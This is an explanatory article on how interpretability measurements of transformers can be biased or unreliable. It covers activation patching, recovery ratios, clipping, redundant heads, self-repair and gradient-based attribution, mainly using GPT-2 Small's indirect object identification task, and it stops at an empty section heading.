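# Bias and reliability of quantitative measurements in neural network interpretability

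## What an interpretability number estimates, and how an estimate can fail

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies which internal parts of a trained neural network contribute to an answer and what information those parts carry. Much of its evidence is numerical, such as the size of one component's effect on an answer, the accuracy with which a simple classifier recovers a concept from the network's internal state, or the number of words over which a piece of information persists. Each figure depends on a limited set of inputs and on the settings researchers chose for the method. A second team using different inputs or settings would usually get a different figure, and the larger the likely difference, the less reliable the first figure is.

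### A small transformer and a test sentence

Most current interpretability work concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. At each position in the text, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, collects information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current vector. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After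 the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any intermediate value in this process, such as the output of one head at one position.

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers have taken it apart so often that a good deal of the evidence on measurement error comes from it. The best-known test for it is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects to make sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They scored the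 model by its logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a problem with using the probability of "Mary" directly. A component that adds 2 to the "Mary" logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the probability was before. The logit difference avoids this problem and also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that merely detects that some name comes next. One weakness is that it rises when a change lowers the "John" logit without raising the "Mary" logit.

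Even a model's measured accuracy on a task depends on how it is scored. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, got 79.7% on 300 sentences of their own. They counted the model as correct only if the first word of its continuation was the right name, so it failed whenever a third word outranked both names. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things on different sets of sentences.

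Many experiments compare the original sentence, called the clean prompt, with a corrupted prompt, which is similar but lacks or alters the information under study. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer. Another corruption changes only the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct ending becomes "John".

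### What each kind of measurement reports

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run and measures how much the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives a minimal version with three runs. The first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second processes "The Colosseum is in" as a baseline. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its stored value from the first run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Research papers repeat this across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts, and often use the results to assemble a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out a behaviour. For example, the circuit of Wang and colleagues has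 26 heads.

Exact patching is slow because it takes two runs for every connection and every prompt, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). Attribution scores, which assign part of an output to each input token or component, are often approximations. One common method multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, by the size of the proposed change to that activation. This gives a linear estimate of the patching effect for all components at once. Other attribution methods delete or disturb input tokens and record the drop in the probability of the answer.

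A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's activations. Its score is usually its accuracy on examples outside its training set. High accuracy shows that a classifier can find the information in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. In an example from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), activations at some layer may predict that a model will refuse a request only because an earlier layer encodes something else that causes both the activations and the refusal.

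Researchers use sparse autoencoders when they have no particular property in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One widely used release for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers. Researchers usually report how strongly a feature fires on a given text and how well a short description of the feature, written by a language model, predicts that firing. Joshi and colleagues note that neither measurement shows that the dictionary is unique.

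Timescale measurements estimate how long information lasts, in tokens. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) used LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. The experiment gave a network two different openings followed by the same words and tracked how long a unit's activation still differed. About 70% of 635 units had a timescale under 3 words, and about 13% had one over 7. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) instead computes the correlation between a transformer's activation at one position and its activation some tokens later (the autocorrelation), and finds that it grows with depth. The same unit could have a long timescale under one definition and a short one under the other.

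### Estimands, estimators and two kinds of error

In statistics, the estimand is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine, and the estimator is the procedure used to estimate it from a finite set of data. For an attention head in GPT-2 Small, the estimand might be the average change in logit difference over every sentence the templates can produce, under a stated rule for corrupting them. The estimator might be the plain average over the 50 sentences tested.

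In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) expresses patching scores and similar measures as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. A fidelity score is hardly defined without the intervention distribution, because changing that distribution can change the score substantially. Asiaee simplified a small image classifier and tested how often the simplified version agreed with the original after internal values from one image's run were swapped into another's. The best version agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but the same version agreed 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

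An estimator's bias is the difference between its average result over repeated samples and the true value. Its standard error is how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For an average over n independently drawn prompts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the single-prompt results divided by √n. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For an unbiased average over a reasonably large number of prompts, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is approximately a 95% confidence interval.

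When no formula exists for a result's uncertainty, researchers can often use the bootstrap. They redraw the data with replacement many times, recompute the result each time, and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did this with 100 redrawn datasets, rerunning their whole search for a circuit on each one. The choice of what to redraw affects the measured uncertainty.

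The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Write θ for the true value, θ̂ for the estimate and E for the average over repeated studies. Each study's error, θ̂ − θ, splits into the distance from this estimate to the estimator's long-run average and the distance from that average to the truth. On squaring and averaging, the cross term comes to zero, which leaves

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = (E[θ̂] − θ)² + E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

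or, in words, mean squared error = bias² + variance. The variance is the square of the standard error, so for an average it shrinks in proportion to 1/n: four times as many prompts halve the standard error. Bias follows no such rule. For some estimators it fades as the data grow, and for others it stays exactly where it was. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give a plain case. If one wording of the instructions makes every test item easier, averaging over more items leaves the shift intact. The confidence interval narrows all the same, around the wrong value.

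Results from GPT-2 Small show how this could happen. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the model on 300 sentences that used eight objects, from "a drink" to "the flowers". It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. A test using mainly sentences about keys would badly underestimate how often the model succeeds, and adding another thousand such sentences would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

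Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same scores or the same ranking. Li and Ni define it as the share of the differences between measured items that would reappear after retraining with a new random seed, which an intraclass correlation estimates. Validity is whether the number captures what the researcher's claim is about. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and trained a probe on the resulting vectors to tell positive from negative. The probe did better than trivially, even on held-out sentences. The model had learned nothing, but its random vectors presumably still carried enough information about which words occurred for the probe to work. The accuracy may well be the same on a second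 try, but it is not evidence that training taught a network about sentiment.

### Where a deterministic network gets its randomness

Interpretability numbers are random because researchers sample the prompts and interventions, just as the average height of 50 people depends on which 50 are measured. A trained network given the same prompt and the same patch returns the same logits every time, and in Asiaee's words, "There is no extra randomness inside the network". The variation has five main sources: the prompts, the choice of counterfactual, the training seed, the settings of the method and, where a language model does the scoring, the judge.

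An estimate depends on which prompts are sampled, because effects vary across prompts. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed exact effects for single connections in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. A new sample can also change the main result. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of 300 sentences and looked in each for the autoencoder feature that best separated failures from successes. The top feature in their original set did not rank first in any of the other four, although the failure rate for sentences about keys was high in all five.

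The counterfactual is the alternative input that supplies the replacement activations, usually the corrupted prompt. Some of the variation between counterfactuals is chance, such as which three random names are drawn, and some comes from a decision about what to study. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different corruptions reveal. Putting new names in the same grammatical roles shows where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing the second "John" with a third name shows which components depend on a name being repeated.

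Li and Ni offer a rule for separating chance variation from the effects of researchers' choices, which they apply to ordinary benchmarks. Under this rule, researchers average over settings if any one could stand in for another and the published result does not name the setting. If the result does name it, they treat each setting as a separate estimand. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt, but Qwen led by 16.6 with two examples. Averaging over the two settings would have put Qwen ahead and hidden the reversal. It also seems wrong to average over corruptions that test different things about an attention head.

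A training seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Two networks that differ only in seed can hold the same information in different coordinates. Li and Ni retrained an image classifier with several seeds and found that the reliability of single vector dimensions was 0.003, rising to 0.813 after they rotated the networks' coordinates to align them. So a claim about "dimension 212" would apply to one training run, while a claim about the information in the whole vector might still hold after retraining.

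Method settings include the score, the way of corrupting a prompt and the rule for averaging. Zhang and Nanda varied the first two in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and found that different choices could lead to different conclusions about a model. A reader who does not know the settings faces the same uncertainty as if they had been drawn at random, as prompts are.

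Language models used as judges can differ from each other, and they can also agree on a description that doesn't fit the case being tested. Two models described the feature that ranked first on the first set of sentences about gifts and drinks. One described it as "encryption and security keys" and the other as "cryptographic keys and key management concepts". The second description had an average score of 96 out of 100, but in the test sentences the feature fired on the ordinary word "keys".

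### One head, one number

Suppose a paper states that patching a certain head lowers the logit difference by 1.2. All the figures that follow are invented.

If the 1.2 is an average over 36 random prompts, and the single-prompt effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6/√36 = 0.1 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.4. With 3,600 prompts the interval would run from 1.18 to 1.22, but a reader given only the 1.2 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

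The spread could come largely from the order of the names. Suppose half of all sentences begin "When Mary and John" and half "When John and Mary", and the head's effect averages 1.7 in the first order and 0.7 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 within each. Pooling the two orders gives the mean of 1.2 and the standard deviation of 0.6, although neither order has an average effect near 1.2. Suppose also that a second team, aiming at the same estimand, writes all its prompts in the first order.

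| Prompts | Average estimate | Standard error | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36, both orders | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3,600, both orders | 1.2 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 36, first order only | 1.7 | 0.055 | 0.5 | 0.253 |
| 3,600, first order only | 1.7 | 0.0055 | 0.5 | 0.250 |

A hundred times more data barely improves the second team's result. With 3,600 prompts, its interval is narrow, about 1.69 to 1.71, but excludes the true value. An estimate from only 36 prompts, drawn from both orders, has a mean squared error 25 times smaller than the second team's estimate from 3,600. The second team's 1.7 would be unbiased if the team had said it was estimating the value only for sentences that begin "When Mary and John".

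The choice of corrupted prompt can change the estimate just as much. Suppose the head copies the correct name forward, adding 1.2 to the logit difference in favour of Mary. Patching in its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names removes that contribution, so the logit difference falls by 1.2. Patching in its activation from the sentence where Mary does the giving makes the head add 1.2 in favour of John instead, so the logit difference falls by 2.4. Each result is correct for its own estimand, and a standard error over prompts, however small, does not reflect the twofold difference between them.

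## Effect sizes from activation patching

In a patching experiment on the sentence about Mary and John, the researcher first runs the clean prompt and stores the output of every attention head. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher replaces one head's output with its stored clean value, and the later layers then compute as usual. The score in all three runs is logit(Mary) − logit(John), even though "John" is the correct ending of the corrupted prompt.

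A shift of 2 logits may be large on one task and small on another, so many studies report a normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run, the patch moved it by 2.1 across a gap of 7, a recovery of 0.3. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. Recovery can fall below 0, because some heads push the output toward the wrong name, or rise above 1, because some patches overshoot.

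Denoising restores a clean activation in the corrupted run. Researchers also do the reverse, called noising, in which they insert a corrupted activation into the clean run and record how far the score falls. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary. The two methods can give very different effect sizes for the same head.

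### The corruption is part of the question

One pair of prompts gives one number, but the estimand is an average. Write x for a clean prompt, x′ for its corrupted partner and c for the rule that turns x into x′. The population effect of head h under denoising is

θ(h, c) = E[patched(x, x′) − corrupted(x′)]

where the average runs over all the pairs that the sentence templates and the rule c can produce. Since c is in the definition, a researcher who changes the corruption is estimating a different quantity.

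The choice of which tokens to corrupt can decide which heads a study finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda looked for the three Name Mover heads of GPT-2 Small, which copy the right name to the output. Their example prompt mentions "John" and "Mary" and then repeats "John." Changing only the second "John," to target the repetition, revealed at most one of the three heads. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" instead, to target the names themselves, revealed all three under almost every variant of the method.

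Some corruptions also put the network into states that never occur in normal use. One method adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. On clean prompts, the Name Movers' attention weight on "Mary" averages 0.58. Adding noise to the second "John" splits their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, gave a recovery of 1.04 when the corruption was a swapped name and 0.49 when it was noise.

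In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) use a tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with zeros breaks the program, which makes the connection seem essential, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, which makes it seem irrelevant. Both results are right, and which one a researcher wants depends on whether they count working out positions as part of the task.

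### Small denominators

Normalised recovery becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 1 on each of ten prompts. On nine of them the gap between clean and corrupted scores is 4, so the recovery is 0.25. On the tenth the gap is 0.1, so the recovery is 10. The mean of the ten ratios is 1.23, which looks like more than full restoration. The ratio of the means, 1 divided by the average gap of 3.61, is 0.28. If the tenth gap were −0.1 instead, the mean of ratios would drop to −0.78 and the ratio of means would still be 0.28.

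The two summaries are related by an identity:

mean of ratios = ratio of means − Cov(recovery, gap) / mean gap

The ratio of means and the mean of ratios agree only when recovery is uncorrelated with the gap. The ratio of means gives more weight to prompts with large gaps, where the corruption had the most effect. It is biased in small samples, but this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of prompts, as long as the average gap is well away from zero. If gaps arbitrarily close to zero keep occurring, and the patch still changes the score on those prompts, the mean of ratios has no population average and the estimate will not converge however many prompts are used.

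Miller and colleagues found that the percentage reported for the best-known circuit depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues had ablated every component outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output, and reported that 87% of the logit difference remained. They averaged the logit differences across prompts before dividing. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was substantially higher, and a few prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent.

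Researchers have tried several fixes for the problems caused by dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the gap and replaces a gap of zero with 1. Taking the absolute value gives a patch that fully restores the clean run a score of −1 when the clean score is below the corrupted one. Replacing zero with 1 mixes a few raw logit values into an average of ratios. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) computes recovery for each example and then averages. Its gaps average 10 to 13 logits, which makes extreme ratios less likely, although a few gaps could still be tiny.

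Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, dropped the ratio from their main results. Their networks score how likely two passages are to share an author, and for some networks the scores were so close together that tiny changes produced very large percentages. Instead, they counted how often the patched network still ranked the same-author passage above the other one. This count is stable but discards the size of the effect, and they returned to percentages to track gradual changes during training.

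### Clipping recovery to the range 0 to 1

Another way to tame extreme ratios is to set every negative recovery to 0 and every recovery above 1 to 1. This creates a bias that more data cannot remove. Take a head with no effect on average, whose recovery on single prompts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Clipping turns the negative half into zeros and leaves the positive half almost untouched, so the average becomes

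0.2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.08

With 1,000 prompts the standard error is about 0.004. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.09 and excludes the true value of zero. The same calculation for other heads gives:

| True mean recovery | Standard deviation across prompts | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

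Clipped scores can make a harmful head appear slightly helpful. They can also rank a useless head with erratic effects above one that reliably contributes 0.1, which is a serious problem for any study that uses them to rank heads.

Asiaee clips recovery in this way because the simplest guaranteed confidence intervals require a bounded score. The intervals are valid for the clipped average, which is Asiaee's stated estimand. Asiaee also argues that extreme values often come from activations outside the network's normal range and are weak evidence about real effects. That seems a fair reason to trim outliers, but clipping at 0 also removes half of the ordinary variation in the scores of a head with no effect. A range of −1 to 1 would leave almost no bias for such a head, but it would make the simplest intervals twice as wide.

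### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda's comparison of scores dates from 2023 and covers models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the reasons behind its results are general. They compared the logit difference with the probability of the right answer and with KL divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution Q has moved from the clean distribution P:

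KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

Researchers can miss heads that push against the correct answer if they measure patching effects by that answer's probability. GPT-2 Small has two such heads, called Negative Name Movers. When the second "John" in the prompt is changed to "Mary", the original answer has an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean across heads, which put the lower threshold at −0.027. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), one of the Negative Name Movers, had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it using probability but detected it using the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with three unrelated names instead, the answer's probability was 0.0005 and they detected neither head using probability.

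The choice of metric also affected where facts seemed to be stored. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the effects of GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks, summed over all layers, were 4.33 times as large at the subject's last token as at its middle tokens when measured by probability. The ratio was 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

They recommended the logit difference, and considered KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits because it covers the whole output. However, KL divergence doesn't show the direction of an effect. It is zero only when the patched output equals the clean one, so a patch that raises "Mary" above its clean probability counts as damage, just like one that lowers it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, also uses logits for patching, on the grounds that the normalised score is more stable.

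### Two heads that cover for each other

Even with a well-behaved score, a patching effect depends on what the other components are doing. Suppose two heads in the same layer both supply the name "Mary", and the later layers need only one of them. The figures are invented:

| Head A | Head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 3.0 |
| corrupted | clean | 2.9 |
| clean | corrupted | 2.9 |
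| corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

Noising either head alone lowers the score by 0.1, about 3% of the gap, and noising both lowers it by 3.0. A researcher who noised one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising makes both heads look important. Restoring either one in the corrupted run raises the score by 2.9, and the two effects add up to nearly twice the gap.

Redundancy in trained networks is usually less complete. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to finish sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated two early feed-forward blocks on this task. Ablating the first alone reduced performance by 0.374 logits and the second alone by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum.

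A network can also hide a head's contribution by changing its behaviour after the intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another layer compensates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads. They first computed a head's direct effect, the part of the right token's logit that comes straight from the head's own output. They then replaced that output with one from unrelated text and compared:

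self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, removing individual heads led to self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

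Part of it requires no backup component at all. Before computing logits, the network divides its final vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Replacing the head's output then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the model Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest when they used an output from other text, and on 100% of those tokens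 when they used zeros.

Researchers disagree about how much of the rest is real compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of it only looks like repair. On the names task, the heads that follow its proposed law are all counterweights, meaning they already oppose the right answer in the clean run. Removing the heads they oppose weakens this opposition, so the score drops less than expected. Results from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggest that real compensation and weakened opposition both occur. As the experimenters removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the suppressing heads' opposition fell towards zero.

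Single-head ablation understates how many heads are involved in a task. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads for the names task, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well two kinds of score separate them from the other heads. It reports the probability that a random backup head scores higher than a random other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Scoring heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact network gives 0.60. Scoring each head by how much its effect grows after removing the three Name Movers gives 0.94, but this requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

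### How interactions enter a single effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived what a patching effect contains in general. Let Y(r, h) be the score when a head's output is in state h and everything that bypasses the head is in state r, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Later layers recompute in every run. Then:

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

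Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third, so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For head A in the table above, that is 0.1 = 2.9 − 2.8. A transformer always has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around every head. The interaction is zero if the later layers just add the contributions of the head and the bypass. Otherwise, its size depends on how much the corruption changes each of them and how nonlinear the later computation is between the four runs.

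Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and treat it as the head's own effect, but the algebra doesn't require this. Exchanging the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns the denoising effect into the negative of the noising effect, so each is an effect in a particular context. The context made a large difference in their measurements on GPT-2 Small. With three unrelated names as the corruption, Name Mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575 logits, but an interaction of −2.281 reduced its noising effect to 0.294, the twelfth largest. Head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, had a denoising effect of only 0.020 and a noising effect of 1.082.

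Ranking heads by the denoising effect avoids the interaction but fails for heads that work only in combination. Nine of the circuit's heads help detect a repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

Researchers could also shrink the interaction by choosing a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one. On the names task, the rank correlation between noising and denoising effects was 0.509 when the corruption used three unrelated names and 0.919 when it only swapped the two original names. But the closer prompt also changes the quantity being estimated, and four heads of the repeated-name mechanism, including head 5.5, are no longer among the top 26 heads under noising.

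Patching heads in groups introduces interactions between the groups. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The 118 heads shift the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is ablated. Measuring every such interaction would mean testing every subset of heads, and each extra head doubles the number of subsets.

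Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result. For one head, this requires only the noising and denoising runs on the same prompts. But the interaction doesn't identify the other components involved. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers had negative interactions, yet their effects barely changed after the Name Movers were ablated.

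### What single-site patching can establish

If patching a head lowers the score by 0.5, a circuit explanation usually assumes that patching it would still lower the score by about 0.5 after a change elsewhere in the model. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, found that patching one site at a time can't, in general, test this assumption.

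An invented example shows why. Suppose head A feeds head B, B copies A, and their outputs a and b both equal 1 on the clean prompt. Under one theory, the score is 2b, and under a rival theory, it is 2b + 5(a − 1)(b − a). Patching A to 0 also changes B to 0, while patching B to 0 leaves A at 1. Both theories predict a score of 0 in each case. No patch to a single head can distinguish them, because the extra term is zero whenever a = 1 or b = a. If the researcher sets A to 0 and holds B at 1, the first theory predicts a score of 2 and the second predicts −3.

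The problem grows with the number of components. A general cubic formula for two components has 10 coefficients, and when the components are linearly related, single patches fix only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, 71% are undetermined. The problem was less extreme in real networks. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two larger Qwen models, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic formulas that Kadu and colleagues considered, but the evidence from single patches was often weak. In 171 runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites at once.

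Their direct test adds the two interventions that single-site patching omits. In both, the researcher changes A. One then forces B to a replacement output, and the other holds B at its clean output. The transport contrast compares B's effect before and after the change to A:

T = [Y(A changed, B changed) − Y(A changed, B clean)] − [Y(A clean, B changed) − Y(A clean, B clean)]

T is zero when corrupting A doesn't change B's effect. For the two redundant heads above, T is (0 − 2.9) − (2.9 − 3.0) = −2.8, because corrupting A increases the size of B's effect from 0.1 to 2.9.

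Kadu and colleagues ran the test in GPT-2 Small with S-Inhibition heads as A and Name Movers as B. In the median run, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest single contrast in a run was typically 17.4% of that effect. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size criteria in all eight sentence templates. One criterion was less strict than its 1% threshold suggests, because the threshold was a percentage of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, which had been about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment. The comparison with control heads was unresolved because most of the controls' contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The registered rule required every criterion to pass, so the result remains exploratory.

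This small contrast is compatible with the large interactions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend. The test sets the Name Mover's output directly, so the S-Inhibition head can't change it, whereas an ordinary patch to an S-Inhibition head can. The test therefore shows that the last steps of the network combine the two forced outputs almost additively, but not that two ordinary single-head effects can be added.

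Even comparisons between patching designs can mislead. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching at first seemed to constrain some interaction less than single-site patching did. The single-site patches had covered a wider range of replacement values, and after Kadu and colleagues matched the ranges the count fell to 9. They recommend that researchers:

1. State which kinds of mechanism are under consideration, and how they summarise each component's output, before using any scores to tune those choices.
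2. Save the internal states that each intervention produces, as well as the scores.
3. Match the ranges of interventions before comparing designs, and use separate data to choose any summary of the activations.
4. Check a fitted model against joint interventions it has not seen before trusting its intervals.
5. Run the four-way contrast before claiming that an effect carries over, state the tested conditions and margins, measure the numerical noise, and report unresolved comparisons as unresolved.
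6. Allow for unequal variances and for prompts that share replacement activations, and choose heads, prompts or templates as the unit of analysis to suit the design.

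## Attribution scores computed from gradients or samples

Exact patching takes too much compute when a study covers many small components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron at each position in the text as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients.

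Write F(a) for the score, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the prompt fixed. Write δ for the change that patching makes to a. Taylor's theorem gives

F(a + δ) − F(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the exact patching effect. On the right, g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only g · δ, the gradient times the activation difference. The terms it drops would be zero if everything after the component were linear.

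Much of the error in attribution patching comes from the later layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which is worse than making no correction.

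### A saturated attention weight

Suppose a head adds w to the logit difference, where w is its attention weight on "Mary". If only one raw attention score a varies, the softmax reduces to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

On the clean prompt, a is 5 and w is 0.993. On the corrupted prompt, a is 0 and w is 0.5, so patching lowers w by exactly 0.493. At a = 5, the slope of w with respect to a is only 0.0066, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 5 × 0.0066 = 0.033, which is 93% below the exact effect. At a = 0, the slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.25, about two and a half times the exact effect. Some researchers take the gradient in the clean run and others in the corrupted run.

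Multiplication can also make a gradient-based estimate exaggerate an effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 feeds both factors of a product, 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15. Setting the input to zero changes the product from 180 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 120, so the linear estimate of the change is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual change.

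Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a to a + δ:

IG = δ · ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ) dt

If only one component moves, this integral equals the exact patching effect. In the product example the average gradient is 60, which gives the correct 180. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. For the attention score, taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step gives:

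| Method | Estimated fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Gradient at a = 5 | 0.033 |
| Gradient at a = 0 | 1.250 |
| Integrated gradients, 1 step | 0.351 |
| Integrated gradients, 2 steps | 0.489 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.494 |
| Exact patching | 0.493 |

### Too few steps and the choice of baseline

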